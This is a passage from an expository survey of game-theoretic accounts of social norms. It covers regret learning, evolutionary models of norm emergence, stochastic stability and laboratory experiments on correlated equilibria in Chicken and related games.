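Part of this objection doesn't apply to the formula. Someone with a fixed $k$ who sees others defect will lower her estimate of $p$, and will defect once it falls below her threshold. Her preferences need not change, so the second role of expectations is enough to explain the decline of cooperation in repeated games. Bicchieri can also reply that expectations are measurable. Researchers can ask people what they expect before they act, or give them information that changes their expectations, and then check whether behaviour follows. If people with the right expectations regularly broke a norm they had seemed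 to care about, that would count against the theory. But this reply works only where somebody has measured the expectations. In a new situation, the theory doesn't predict which cues people will notice or which norm those cues will bring to mind.

### Norms that people follow for their own sake

In *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, Kelly and Davis object that Bicchieri's definition is too narrow. They argue that people have evolved psychological mechanisms for picking up the rules of their group, much as children pick up a language. Children as young as three look for signs that a rule governs some behaviour. Once someone has fully acquired a rule, she is motivated to follow it and to punish those who break it, whether or not she benefits. Kelly and Davis find this motivation behind rules of etiquette, religion, language and even logic. In their view, a norm is social because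 people learn it from others.

Kelly and Davis think Bicchieri leaves out people who value a rule for its own sake, because she defines social norms by conditional preferences and classes rules that people follow unconditionally as moral. But someone can value a rule for its own sake and still follow it only under certain conditions. A person may value reciprocity in this way and still see no point in it among people who never return a favour. Kelly and Davis themselves say that intrinsic motivation doesn't imply unconditional compliance, and Bicchieri allows for people who comply without any prospect of reward or punishment because they find others' expectations reasonable. Her definition does exclude people who would keep to a rule of etiquette or religion even if everyone else gave it up. She can accept this, since she means the definition to mark off one kind of rule, not to cover everything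 that people call a norm.

The disagreement has practical consequences. People who follow a norm conditionally will drop it once they learn that others have, while people who have come to value it for its own sake may only become angry with the others. Kelly and Davis conclude that the two approaches are largely compatible and that Bicchieri's describes an important subset of norms.

Neither conditional preferences nor a general readiness to learn norms can explain why a group has one norm and not another. In the prisoner's dilemma with a norm, people do what they expect others to do, so an expectation of either cooperation or defection proves correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes Bicchieri's account as limited because it doesn't show how expectations become self-fulfilling. Bicchieri and Sontuoso think that a long-run explanation has to be evolutionary. They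 suggest that a pattern of behaviour may begin by chance, and that people may come to regard it as right simply because it has lasted.

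## Mathematical models of how a population settles on one norm

Vanderschraaf, Gintis and Bicchieri all assume that people already have similar expectations of one another. Mathematical models of learning and evolution begin with people who share no expectations and have only a simple rule for changing their behaviour, such as learning from regret, copying whoever is doing well, or responding to what others have done recently. A modeller can also run the same population many times to see whether it always settles on the same norm.

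### Learning from regret

Aumann's theorem is about people who reason flawlessly from a common prior. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, showed that people who play the same game over and over can manage with much less. Each player knows her own payoffs and remembers what everyone did, but she needn't know the others' payoffs or predict their behaviour. After each round she considers the action she has just taken, and works out how much better she would have done if she had chosen something else every time she took it. If her latest action was $j$, then after $t$ rounds her regret at not having played $k$ instead is

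$$R(j,k) = \max\Bigl\{\tfrac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau}\bigl[u_i(k, a_{-i}^{\tau}) - u_i(j, a_{-i}^{\tau})\bigr],\; 0\Bigr\}.$$

The sum covers every past round $\tau$ in which she played $j$, and $a_{-i}^{\tau}$ is what the others played in that round. In the next round, she switches to $k$ with probability $R(j,k)/\mu$ and otherwise repeats $j$. The constant $\mu$ is large enough that she always has some chance of repeating $j$.

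In Aumann's game of Chicken, a player gets 7 for being aggressive towards someone who yields, 6 if both yield, 2 for yielding to an aggressor and 0 if both are aggressive. Suppose a player has yielded in six of the first ten rounds, and the other player yielded in five of those six. She earned 5 × 6 + 2 = 32 in those six rounds and would have earned 5 × 7 = 35 by being aggressive, so her regret, averaged over the ten rounds, is 3/10. If she yielded in the latest round and $\mu$ is 20, she has a 1.5% chance of being aggressive in the next. If the other player had yielded in only three of the six rounds, she would have earned 24 by yielding and 21 by being aggressive, so she would have no regret and would certainly yield again.

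Hart and Mas-Colell prove that if everyone follows this rule, the record of play, meaning the share of past rounds in which each combination of actions occurred, approaches the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. A player's regret is the amount by which this record fails the test for a correlated equilibrium when past frequencies replace the probabilities $p$. The record therefore passes the test if no player has any regret, and most of the proof shows that regrets shrink to zero.

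Players in this model send no signals. Their choices become correlated because everyone reacts to the same past, which Hart and Mas-Colell call "a natural coordination device". The chance that a player repeats the previous choice also matters. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor can pass if both step to their own left or both to their own right. If each always changed sides after blocking the other, they would move together and block each other forever. Because each sometimes stays where she is, eventually one will move while the other doesn't.

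Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra had already reached the same set of equilibria by another route in 1997. Their players forecast what the others will do and choose the best response to that forecast. The forecasts have to be calibrated, which means that when a player forecasts a 70% chance that the other will yield, the other yields about 70% of the time. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, later obtained a similar result for players who know only their own actions and the payoffs they have received. These players don't even know how many others there are.

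Nash equilibria are harder to learn than correlated equilibria. According to Skyrms, no rule that uses only a player's own payoffs and the frequencies of past play always leads to a Nash equilibrium. Coarse correlated equilibria are a little easier to learn than correlated equilibria, because a player only needs to check whether she would have done better by taking the same action every time.

### Many equilibria, good and bad

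The theorem does not determine which correlated equilibrium the record will approach. In Chicken, the set includes the two lopsided outcomes, a coin flip between them, Aumann's three cards, and devices that regularly produce clashes. The record gets close to this set and stays close, but it need not settle at any one point. It can stay inside the set permanently only if play settles on a Nash equilibrium in which no one randomises, because players with no regrets keep repeating their latest actions. Otherwise the record keeps leaving the set, by smaller and smaller amounts.

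Regret learning can therefore explain why strictly dominated actions die out. Where several norms are possible, the theorem does not predict which one people will end up with. An observer would find the players' choices correlated, but this is not enough for a norm in Bicchieri's sense, because the players only remember how others have played and have no beliefs about what anyone ought to do.

Barman and Ligett (2015), in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, showed that no fast method, including learning, can guarantee finding a good equilibrium in general unless P = NP. They study games with many players and a compact description. Fast methods can find some correlated equilibrium in many such games, but finding one with a higher total payoff than the worst is NP-hard, and the same is true for coarse correlated equilibria. A fast method for either problem would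 also solve a vast range of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

Their proof turns a hard search into a game. Suppose that ten people have a huge number of possible joint plans, and that it is hard to find out whether any plan yields a total of 100 or more. They share the yield of whatever plan they carry out equally, but each person can opt out. If anyone does, those who stay in get nothing. Someone who opts out alone gets 10, and if two or more opt out, they get 5 each.

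Everyone opting out is then an equilibrium with a total of 50. If some plan yields at least 100, carrying out the best plan is a better equilibrium, since each person's share is at least the 10 they would get by opting out alone. If no plan yields that much, opting out is better for each person whatever the others do, so no other equilibrium exists. Anyone who could quickly tell whether a better equilibrium exists could therefore quickly tell whether some plan yields at least 100. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023) points out that it is hard even to decide whether a better equilibrium exists, without having to find it.

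This result concerns the hardest cases. With two drivers at a crossing, finding the best correlated equilibrium is easy. Barman and Ligett also give a fast method for finding nearly the best approximate equilibrium in games where each player's payoff depends only on her own action and a short summary of everyone's actions, as in some models of markets and traffic congestion. The result does rule out a general argument that a norm must be good because people learned it by trial and error.

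### Superstitions that coordinate people

In *Evolution of social norms and correlated equilibria* (Morsky and Akçay, 2019), people have beliefs about signals, which regret learners lack, and these beliefs evolve. A norm combines a prescription for what its holder should do after each event she may observe with a description of what other people will do after the events they observe. The events themselves don't affect anyone's payoff. A press release about the model, *How superstitions spread* (2019), gives the example of a cyclist who meets another at a crossing and sees a cat instead of a traffic light. She may believe that a black cat means she should stop, or that it means the other cyclist will stop.

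Morsky and Akçay ask whether evolution can replace Gintis's choreographer, acting as a "blind choreographer" that nobody designed. People in their model start without any particular beliefs, pick some up at random, and imitate the beliefs of those who do well. A person obeys a norm's prescription only if that makes sense given the norm's description, and otherwise plays the best Nash equilibrium strategy of the underlying game.

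*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) sets out classes of norms. Suppose that whenever two cyclists meet, one sees a black cat and the other a white cat, and that going and stopping have the payoffs of aggression and yielding in Chicken. There are four possible prescriptions for what a cyclist should do (stop on black only, stop on white only, always stop, always go) and the same four descriptions of what others do, so there are sixteen possible norms. Twelve are null norms, whose prescriptions are not the best response to their own descriptions, such as "I always go, and so does everyone else." The other four are rational.

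| What she does | What she expects others to do | Class of norm |
|---|---|---|
| Stops on black, goes on white | Stop on black, go on white | Consistent |
| Goes on black, stops on white | Go on black, stop on white | Consistent |
| Always goes | Always stop | Inconsistent |
| Always stops | Always go | Inconsistent |

All four norms in the table are also "empirically validatable", because each prescription is a best response to what people who hold some rational norm actually do. Someone who always goes expects others to stop. She is correct about people who always stop, and they correctly expect her to go, but she will crash into people who share her norm because they won't stop either. A norm is consistent if its prescription is still the best response when everyone holds it.

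Morsky and Akçay prove that only consistent norms can be evolutionarily stable. A norm is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone holds it, a different norm held by a few people cannot spread. Gintis relied on culture to give people matching expectations, but in Morsky and Akçay's model, matching beliefs tend to outlast mismatched ones because people who hold them do better with one another.

The model does not favour either consistent norm in this example. Cyclists who follow the same cat rule average 4.5 with each other. If they follow opposite rules, both stop half the time and crash the other half, for an average of 3. The rule with more followers at the start will therefore spread, and nothing about the crossing or the cats determines which rule that is.

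The model also holds people's payoffs fixed, so it cannot explain why they come to care about a norm. *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms* (2025) begins to address this by modeling how cooperation, belief in its value and the preference for conforming to others evolve together.

### When a signal stops working

Real signals are seldom perfect opposites like the two cats. Morsky and Akçay found that how events are correlated affects which norms are possible and can make a social dilemma better or worse. Puelma Touzel works this out for the game of Chicken, in the terms researchers use for simulations with learning machines.

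Two drivers each choose to stop or go. If both go, they crash and each gets 0. If both stop, each gets $B$. If only one stops, that driver gets 1 and the other gets $B + L$, so $L$ measures the temptation to exploit a driver who stops. Each driver sees red or green. Let $b$ be the probability that both see the same colour and $g$ the probability that both see green. The rule is to stop on red and go on green.

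A driver who sees red doesn't know what the other driver sees. If he has red too, she would gain $L$ by going, and if he has green, she would lose 1. Let $q$ be the chance that he has red, given that she does. She should stop if $qL < 1 - q$. Writing $q$ in terms of $b$ and $g$ turns this into

$$b < \frac{1 + 2gL}{1 + 2L}.$$

Above this threshold, stopping on red is no longer rational, because the other driver is too often stopping as well. By a similar calculation, going on green is best if $b < 1 - 2g/L$.

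A well-designed light never shows green both ways, so $g$ is 0 and the threshold is $1/(1+2L)$. Halving the payoffs in Aumann's Chicken gives $B = 3$ and $L = 1/2$, so players will still follow the signal if it tells both to yield up to half the time. If $L$ rises to 1, both drivers can see red at most a third of the time. The signal raises average payoffs more when the temptation to go is stronger. At the threshold, each driver averages 2.63 when $L$ is 1/2, compared with 2.33 in the mixed equilibrium, and 2.67 when $L$ is 1, compared with 2. The gain is larger because drivers who choose independently crash more often when they have more to gain by going.

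To see which rule would spread, Puelma Touzel uses replicator dynamics, a standard model of imitation in which a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average:

$$\dot{x}_n = x_n\,(f_n - \bar{f}).$$

Here $x_n$ is the share of people using strategy $n$, $\dot{x}_n$ is its rate of change, $f_n$ is the strategy's average payoff against the current population, and $\bar{f}$ is the average payoff across the whole population. Some people follow the signal, some do the opposite, some always go, and some play the mixed equilibrium.

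The mixed equilibrium hardly ever lasts, and changing the share of people using each strategy by a thousandth was enough to dislodge it. Every strategy earns the same against people who randomise in equilibrium proportions, so a few people who follow the signal lose nothing when they meet randomisers and gain when they meet each other. The strategy of always going is never stable. When $b$ is one half, nearly every starting point leads to following the signal. As $b$ falls, doing the opposite of the signal also becomes stable, and a substantial share of starting points lead to it.

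Drivers who do the opposite of what the signal says both go, and crash, whenever both see red, so the two rules are not equivalent here. With Aumann's payoffs, doing the opposite can survive in the model if both drivers see red in fewer than a third of encounters. But Puelma Touzel leaves out people who always stop, and they do well among drivers who crash so often. Including them lowers the limit to one fifth. The signal's properties can therefore determine which norm emerges when it often shows red both ways, but the starting point matters more as the signals come closer to being perfect opposites.

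### How people come to use one asymmetry

Whoever builds such a model chooses in advance which cue people use to coordinate, though in reality they could use almost any cue. The evolutionary theorist Ilan Eshel remarked in 2005 that letting the person with the longer thumb win every dispute would prevent fights just as well as letting the owner win. He concluded that without information about history, game theory cannot explain the rules we observe.

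In *Invention and Evolution of Correlated Conventions*, Herrmann and Skyrms (2025) built a model in which the population invents its own asymmetries. Two individuals contest a resource. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both yield, each gets 2, and if both fight, each gets nothing. Every individual has an endless list of visible traits, such as thumb length or feather brightness, and the model sets each newcomer's traits at random.

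The population begins with one individual who always fights and one who always yields. In each round, a random draw usually leads to contests, after which individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoffs and pass on their strategies. Occasionally the draw instead produces an inventor, who introduces a new rule about one of the traits, either "fight if yours is larger, otherwise yield" or the reverse.

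Two individuals with the same rule never clash and average a payoff of 2. If they use opposite rules about the same trait, they average 1, because both fight or both yield. If they use different traits, their choices are independent and they average 1.5. Only a population in which everyone follows the same rule is evolutionarily stable. Every such population averages 2, so the payoffs favour having a convention over having none, but do not favour one trait over another.

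Conventions took a long time to appear in the simulations. Herrmann and Skyrms counted a convention as having taken over when more than three quarters of the population followed a single conditional rule. This had happened in 5.6% of runs after 100 rounds and in 26.2% after 600, the most their computers could handle. Populations with a convention also grew much larger than those without one, which might help them in competition between groups.

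The first rule invented had an advantage but often lost. In a separate set of 300 runs, 40.6% of the conventions that took over were not the first invented, and 21.2% were the third or later. Herrmann and Skyrms suggest reading the order of invention as an order of salience, with the most noticeable trait first. On that reading, salience makes a convention more likely to take over but does not guarantee it. The percentages depend on the set-up. For instance, nobody dies and inventions become rarer as the population grows, which probably helps early rules keep their lead.

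### Mirror-image rules that are not equally likely

In Gintis's contest over land, "the first to arrive keeps it" and "the latecomer takes it" are equally good solutions. If nothing else distinguished them, the rule a society adopted would depend only on its history, and about half of all societies should have each rule. Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018) found in *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* that this split changes completely if people can choose whom they meet.

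In each round of the simulations, every agent visits another agent, and the two play a contest like Chicken. An agent learns separately how to behave as a host, how to behave as a visitor, and whom to visit. Each option has a score that rises with the payoffs it brings and fades over time. Apart from occasional random errors, the agent chooses each option with probability proportional to its score. When agents visited one another at random, and hosts and visitors had the same payoffs, half of the populations settled on hosts fighting and visitors yielding, which corresponds to a rule of ownership. In the other half, hosts yielded to visitors.

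When agents also learned whom to visit, the rule that hosts give way was by far the most common result. This held for populations of 20 to 2,000 and for nearly all payoffs that were the same for hosts and visitors. Populations often settled on this rule even when payoffs moderately favoured the ownership rule.

Suppose one agent happens to yield a little more often than others when hosting. Visitors do well with her, so they come back and learn to be aggressive when visiting. She learns to yield to them and becomes a hub with many aggressive visitors. When she goes out, she does best by visiting another host who yields, and she learns to be aggressive there. Such hubs find each other, and they yield at home and are aggressive when visiting. The rest of the population soon learns the same rule.

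Chance determines which agents become hubs, but the direction of the process isn't random, because only visitors choose whom they meet. A historian who looked only at the underlying contest would miss this cause and attribute the result to chance.

Yet animals often defend territories, and human societies widely respect ownership. Foley and colleagues infer that holding a territory has substantial value in itself, so ownership is more than an arbitrary way to avoid fights. Their model assumes that a host who gives way loses little and can easily find another place. The results might differ if territories were scarce and necessary for survival. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker had already suggested in 1976 that owners often have slightly more to gain from winning. The value of possession therefore counteracts the effect of partner choice, and both are part of the structure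 of the situation. The model seems to fit hospitality, where hosts give way to guests, better than it fits land.

### Rare mistakes and the very long run

A population can also leave one norm for another. The economist Peyton Young has studied this since the 1990s, using models in which people occasionally make mistakes. In *The Evolution of Social Norms* (2015), he describes a population in which one person at a time reconsiders what to do. She usually chooses the best response to others' behaviour, but occasionally does something else out of inattention, experimentation or unusual beliefs. Since any action is possible at any time, the population can eventually get from any pattern of behaviour to any other. In the long run, the share of time it spends in each pattern does not depend on where it started. A pattern is called stochastically stable if the population still spends a substantial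 share of its time in it as mistakes become extremely rare.

In one version, a person chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where $U$ is the payoff she would get from it. Costly mistakes are then rarer than cheap ones, and all mistakes become rarer as $\beta$ increases. For many coordination games, the long-run share of time in state $x$ has a simple formula:

$$m(x) = \frac{e^{\beta\rho(x)}}{\sum_y e^{\beta\rho(y)}}.$$

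The function $\rho$ is called a potential. Whenever one person changes her action, $\rho$ changes by exactly as much as her own payoff does.

In the stag hunt, suppose each of the two hunters now gets 3 if both hunt stag, 2 for hunting hares and nothing for hunting stag alone. Both hunting stag and both hunting hares are still strict equilibria, and both hunters prefer the first. Each day one hunter, chosen at random, reconsiders her choice. Suppose $e^{\beta}$ is 100. If the other hunts stag, she gives up 1 by choosing hares, and the odds of this mistake are 1 to 100. If the other hunts hares, she gives up 2 by choosing stag, and the odds are 1 to 100², or 1 to 10,000.

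Let the potential be 0 when the hunters do different things. It is then 1 when both hunt stag, since a hare hunter gains 1 by joining a stag hunter, and 2 when both hunt hares, since a lone stag hunter gains 2 by giving up. The formula gives these long-run shares:

| State | Potential | Weight | Share of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt hares | 2 | 10,000 | 99.0% |
| Both hunt stag | 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
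| One hunts each (two states) | 0 | 1 + 1 | 0.02% |

These shares are the same whether the hunters begin with stag or with hares. If they begin with stag, both are hunting hares after about 200 days on average. Returning to stag takes about 20,000 days, or 55 years. Both hunters would be better off with stag, but the process favours hares because a hunter who thinks the other equally likely to do either gets 2 on average from hares and 1.5 from stag. Game theorists call such an equilibrium risk-dominant. Young notes that it need not be the best one for people.

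When mistakes are rarer, the long-run prediction holds more of the time but takes longer to come true. If $e^{\beta}$ is 1,000, the hunters spend 99.9% of their days hunting hares in the long run. But a pair that starts with stag takes about five and a half years to switch to hares, and then more than 5,000 years to switch back.

Larger groups can take far longer. Suppose that each of thirty hunters is equally likely to meet any of the others, and that hunting stag is best only if at least twenty of the other 29 do it. A group that hunts stag will continue until at least ten people mistakenly hunt hares at the same time. If each person makes this mistake 1% of the time, independently of the rest, the chance that ten or more of the other 29 make it at once is about one in six trillion. Switching from hares to stag would take twenty simultaneous mistakes, so hunting hares still prevails in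 the long run, but no actual group would last long enough for that to happen.

The prediction also depends on what kind of mistakes people make. Young considers a version of the model in which people make every mistake equally often, however much they lose by it. The pair of hunters would then spend as much time hunting stag as hunting hares, because a single mistake is enough to unsettle either pattern. The group of thirty would still spend more time hunting hares, because ten mistakes are still much more likely than twenty.

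A norm can change sooner in a small, close-knit group, where a respected person may be able to start the change by setting an example. Young adds that such a person may also have the most to lose if nobody follows. Once enough people have changed, the rest have a reason to join them, and the new norm spreads quickly. Young therefore expects norms to last for long periods and then change suddenly, and he looks for this pattern in field examples such as foot binding in China.

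The same reasoning applies to many communities at once. If many isolated pairs of hunters played this game for long enough with $e^{\beta}$ at 100, about one pair in a hundred would be hunting stag on any given day, although all the pairs faced the same situation. The structure of the game determines how common each norm is among the pairs, but the norm a particular pair has that day depends on its own history of mistakes. Where norms take centuries to change, communities may still have the ones they happened to start with.

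## Laboratory experiments on signals and expectations

The people in these models follow whatever rule the modeller gives them. In laboratory experiments, real people play a game, are paid according to how well they do, and can ignore any signal they receive. In some experiments, the experimenter acts as the mediator in Aumann's definition and recommends actions. In others, the experimenter changes people's beliefs about what others do or think is right, and checks whether their choices change.

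### Following a mediator's advice

Timothy Cason and Tridib Sharma published an early test in 2007, which Duffy and Feltovich describe. Subjects played a game of Chicken. If only one player yielded, she got 9 and the other got 48. If both yielded, each got 39, and if neither did, each got 3. A mediator recommended that both yield a quarter of the time, and recommended each of the two outcomes in which only one player yields three eighths of the time. Each subject saw only her own recommendation. Two players who always obeyed would average about 31 each, compared with 21 in the mixed equilibrium (Duffy and Feltovich give 20.4). Subjects followed roughly 80% of the recommendations and earned well over 21, though less than 31.

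That is a high rate, because a subject who heard "yield" had nothing to gain by obeying. There was a 40% chance that the other player had heard "yield" too. If the other player obeyed, yielding and aggression would both pay 21 on average (0.4 × 39 + 0.6 × 9 for yielding, and 0.4 × 48 + 0.6 × 3 for aggression). A little disobedience could therefore make aggression the better choice. If other people disobeyed each recommendation 20% of the time, the other player would yield 44% of the time, and aggression would pay 22.8 on average, compared with 22.2 for yielding.

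Cason and Sharma also paired subjects with a computer program that always followed its advice, and subjects then followed their own advice more often, even when another person received the program's earnings. The earlier disobedience therefore seems to have come from doubt about what the other player would do, not from envy or kindness towards that player. The experimenters had announced the probabilities of the signals, so everyone started with the same beliefs about them. But Aumann's common prior also includes beliefs about what people will do, which no announcement could give subjects and which Gintis expects to come from culture.

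Following the advice from Cason and Sharma's device also had a higher expected payoff than any even-handed lottery over the Nash equilibria, so subjects may have obeyed simply because the advice looked profitable. Duffy and Feltovich tested this with four devices. Their 192 subjects, mostly undergraduates in Pittsburgh, played the Chicken game described earlier, in which players get 7 each if both yield and nothing if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 3 and the other gets 9. Each subject played 20 rounds with advice and 20 without, against changing opponents, and was paid a dollar per point for two random rounds. Duffy and Feltovich stressed in the instructions that following the advice was optional.

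| Device | Both yield | One yields | Clash | Payoff if all obey | Advice followed | Expected by chance | Payoff earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| Nash | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| Very good | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |

The chance rates assume a player who ignores the advice and plays the mixed equilibrium, in which she yields 60% of the time. Her choices would still match the device's recommendations about half the time.

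The first three devices are correlated equilibria. The "very good" one pays most but is not an equilibrium. A player who hears "yield" knows there is an 8/9 chance that the other player heard it too, so she would earn 8 on average from aggression and about 6.6 from obeying. Subjects obeyed "yield" about three quarters of the time in the first five rounds and only a little over half the time in the last five. Since obedience fell, they evidently weren't just trying to please the experimenter.

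Even good advice did little to raise earnings. Subjects averaged 5.44 with the good device and 5.39 with no advice, because both members of a pair followed the advice in only 53% of encounters. Duffy and Feltovich found no significant difference in earnings between the four devices. In their experiment, the theory predicted the direction in which advice based on an equilibrium would change people's behavior, but not the size of the change.

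### Why the bad device failed

The bad device, like the good one, is a strict correlated equilibrium, so it could be a convention under Vanderschraaf's wider definition, but subjects hardly followed it. Duffy and Feltovich infer that correlated equilibria may matter in practice mainly when they improve on the Nash equilibria.

If they are right, a theory in which any equilibrium could become a norm allows far too much. Payoffs would not only determine which patterns are stable but also rule out many stable patterns that leave people worse off than they could be, so history would have less effect on which norm a society adopts.

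But the bad device differs from the good one in another way, which its low payoff hides. In this game aggression is worthwhile only if the other player yields more than 60% of the time. With the good device, a player who hears "aggressive" knows that the other has heard "yield", so she should obey if she expects at least 60% of people to obey. With the bad device, the other player has heard "yield" with probability 2/3 and "aggressive" with probability 1/3. If people obey any signal with probability $f$, he will yield with probability

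$$\tfrac{2}{3}f + \tfrac{1}{3}(1-f) = \tfrac{1+f}{3},$$

which is above 60% only if $f$ is above 80%. The good device can therefore tolerate twice as much disobedience as the bad one.

Subjects obeyed often enough to make obedience worthwhile in the good treatment but not in the bad one. In the bad treatment, a player who heard "aggressive" could expect the other player to yield just under 60% of the time, so her choice made almost no difference to her expected earnings. Duffy and Feltovich found no significant link between obeying that signal and earning more. Subjects may have rejected the device because it was wasteful or because it works only when nearly everybody obeys, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

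Duffy and Feltovich's experiment also does not test whether a bad norm would last. The subjects came to the laboratory with no habit of obeying the device and no reason to think that others had one. Everyone around a person born into a society with a bad norm already complies, so obeying the bad device would be strictly best for her. A better test of persistence would surround subjects with robots that obey a bad device, as Cason and Sharma's robots obeyed a good one, and then replace the robots with people one at a time. Duffy and Feltovich's result shows that it is hard to start a wasteful norm by announcing it. This is compatible with Bicchieri's example of women who wear a veil that most of them dislike, since nobody had to persuade them to adopt a new practice.

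### Signals that people have to interpret

Some signals name an action, as when a mediator says "yield", while others, such as a riverbed or a black cat, have to be interpreted. Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016), in *Coordination via correlation*, compared the two kinds in a game like Lahno's, where a couple chooses between the wrestling and the cinema. If both players chose X, the Red player got 9 and the Blue player 3. If both chose Y, the payoffs were reversed, and if they chose differently, neither got anything. The 214 subjects, undergraduates in Hong Kong, played 60 rounds each. Before each round, a computer showed some pairs a randomly chosen action (X or Y) and others a randomly chosen meaningless symbol (@ or #), with both players in a pair seeing the same one. The remaining pairs saw nothing. Some subjects kept the same partner throughout, and others changed partners within a group of six.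 The table shows how often the two players chose the same action.

| Announcement | Changing partners | Same partner |
|---|---|---|
| An action | 91% | 86% |
| A symbol | 58% | 91% |
| None | 55% | 87% |

When subjects played with changing partners, the wording of a signal mattered a great deal, although in theory it is irrelevant because a mediator could always replace a symbol with the action it stands for. Every group that saw the names of actions learned to follow them, and by the last ten rounds these subjects coordinated 99% of the time. Subjects who saw symbols did hardly better than those who saw no signal, because they had to agree on what the symbols meant before they could use them.

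Five of the nine groups that saw symbols agreed on what they meant. In three of them @ came to mean X, and in the other two it came to mean Y. Among pairs who stayed together, six out of eight agreed on a meaning, but again not all on the same one. "@ means X" may have been more common because X comes before Y in the alphabet and @ sits to the left of # on the keyboard, but both codes worked and gave the same payoffs. All these groups had the same game and the same symbols, so the differences between their codes must have come from what happened in the early rounds.

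### Taking turns

In this experiment, seven of the nine fixed pairs who saw the names of actions followed them, and six of the eight who saw symbols used those. The other two of these eight took turns. Turn-taking was usual only among fixed pairs who saw no announcement, seven of nine of whom adopted it. Most of them swapped every round, but in one pair each player in turn got her preferred outcome for about thirty rounds in a row. These results don't support Skyrms's summary that subjects with a fixed partner learned to ignore all recommendations and took turns instead.

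Players who take turns average 6 each without depending on luck, the same average as players who follow the computer's announcements. Their correlating device is their shared history, because the player who got their way last time gives way this time. Partners who stay together can use this history without help, which is why the announcements did not raise their overall rate of coordination. Strangers have no shared history, so they need an outside signal.

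Some groups settled on an unequal pattern. In one fixed pair, the players ignored the announcements and chose the Red player's favourite outcome in 82% of rounds, including each of the last ten, although the announcements offered a fair alternative. Red earned over 7 on average and Blue under 3. Another pair leaned towards Blue's favourite for a time, but in the last ten rounds each player insisted on their own favourite and both earned nothing. With changing partners and no announcements, four of the nine groups coordinated far more often on X than on Y. One of them coordinated on X in 84% of encounters and never on Y.

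These equilibria are bad for one side, but they waste nothing, since the two players share 12 points whenever they coordinate. Duffy and Feltovich's bad device gave both players the same payoff but wasted a good deal. The comparison is rough, because the games differ and nobody recommended the unequal outcomes, but it suggests that people are quicker to reject a norm that makes everyone poorer than one that favours some of them. A player in the disadvantaged role can't gain by refusing alone unless the other side eventually gives in.

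### Correlation without a mediator

An experiment that provides a ready-made signal tests whether people follow it but does not explain how such signals arise. Some researchers have therefore removed the mediator, as Diego Moreno and John Wooders did in 1998 by letting subjects send messages to one or both of the other players before the game. In their game, three players each choose heads or tails. If all three choices match, two allied players win 1 each and the third loses 2. Otherwise, the allies lose 1 each and the third wins 2. If all three choose at random and independently, the allies win only one time in four, but if they secretly agree on heads or tails, they win half the time. Duffy and Feltovich report that the allies' choices were highly correlated, so a Nash equilibrium, in which people choose independently, described the results poorly.

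When people do not talk or meet the same partner again, their choices show little sign of correlation. In the rounds without advice, Duffy and Feltovich's subjects clashed 16% of the time, as the mixed equilibrium predicts, and paired players' choices were no more correlated than chance would produce. Behaviour came close to the mixed equilibrium in seven of the sixteen sessions, but the column players tended to be the aggressive ones in six, and the row players in three.

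Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Empirical Relevance of Correlated Equilibrium*, asked whether an efficient correlated equilibrium can emerge without an outside signal, as the theory of regret learning suggests it might. In Chicken it did not. Average behaviour came close to one of the lopsided Nash equilibria under some conditions, and under others the players colluded. But in a game resembling matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors, average behaviour came close to a correlated equilibrium that pays more than the game's only Nash equilibrium. This result goes further than Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, which doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium. The experiments also show that whether people seem to learn a good equilibrium depends on the game.

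People may expect correlation even where nothing produces it. *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light* (Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues, 2024) describes a study published in 2022 in which Cason and colleagues asked subjects to predict how others would play a game. Subjects tended to predict that the players' choices would be correlated, although the players had no shared signal.

Anufriev and colleagues had subjects act as the mediator. Each subject had five attempts to design a device for each of five games played by rational robots. Subjects earned money only if the robots had reason to obey every recommendation, and they earned more the higher the worse-off robot's payoff was. Most subjects found the best device for the game of the wrestling and the cinema (79%) and for matching pennies (73%). Only 37% found it for the prisoner's dilemma, and 30% and 18% for two versions of Chicken. In Chicken,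 however, more than 90% designed some device that the robots would obey.

In the prisoner's dilemma, many subjects kept recommending cooperation, which no signal can induce in a self-interested robot. Concern for other people can't explain this, since all the players were robots. The subjects seem to have overestimated what a recommendation can achieve when it goes against the players' interests. People can evidently devise a signal that coordinates players when the fair outcome is also stable, but they find it harder when fairness and self-interest conflict. However, the subjects had instructions, a payment scheme and five attempts, which people who drift into a custom do not have.

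### Committing before the signal arrives

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, people have reason to accept the device before they see their signals, but perhaps not afterwards. Skyrms describes an experiment by Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta (2020) that gave people the chance to bind themselves in advance. The game has these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3, 3 | 4, 1 | 1, 1 |
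| Y | 1, 1 | 2, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Z | 1, 4 | 0, 0 | 5, 2 |

The only Nash equilibrium is X and A, which gives each player 3. The device picks one of the three outcomes on the diagonal with equal probability, which gives each player an average of 3.33. A player who expects the other to accept the device therefore averages 3.33 by accepting it too, but at most 2.67 by settling on a fixed action. However, the device sometimes assigns Y to the row player, which gives her 2 when X would give her 4. In the experiment, she could avoid that temptation by committing to the device at the start, after which a computer would choose for her.

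A large majority refused to commit and then played the Nash equilibrium. The strains of commitment cannot be the whole explanation, since a person who committed had no later chance to back out. A more likely reason is that people feared the other player would refuse. Someone who commits while the other plays the Nash equilibrium averages only 1.67, so committing risks a large loss for a small possible gain.

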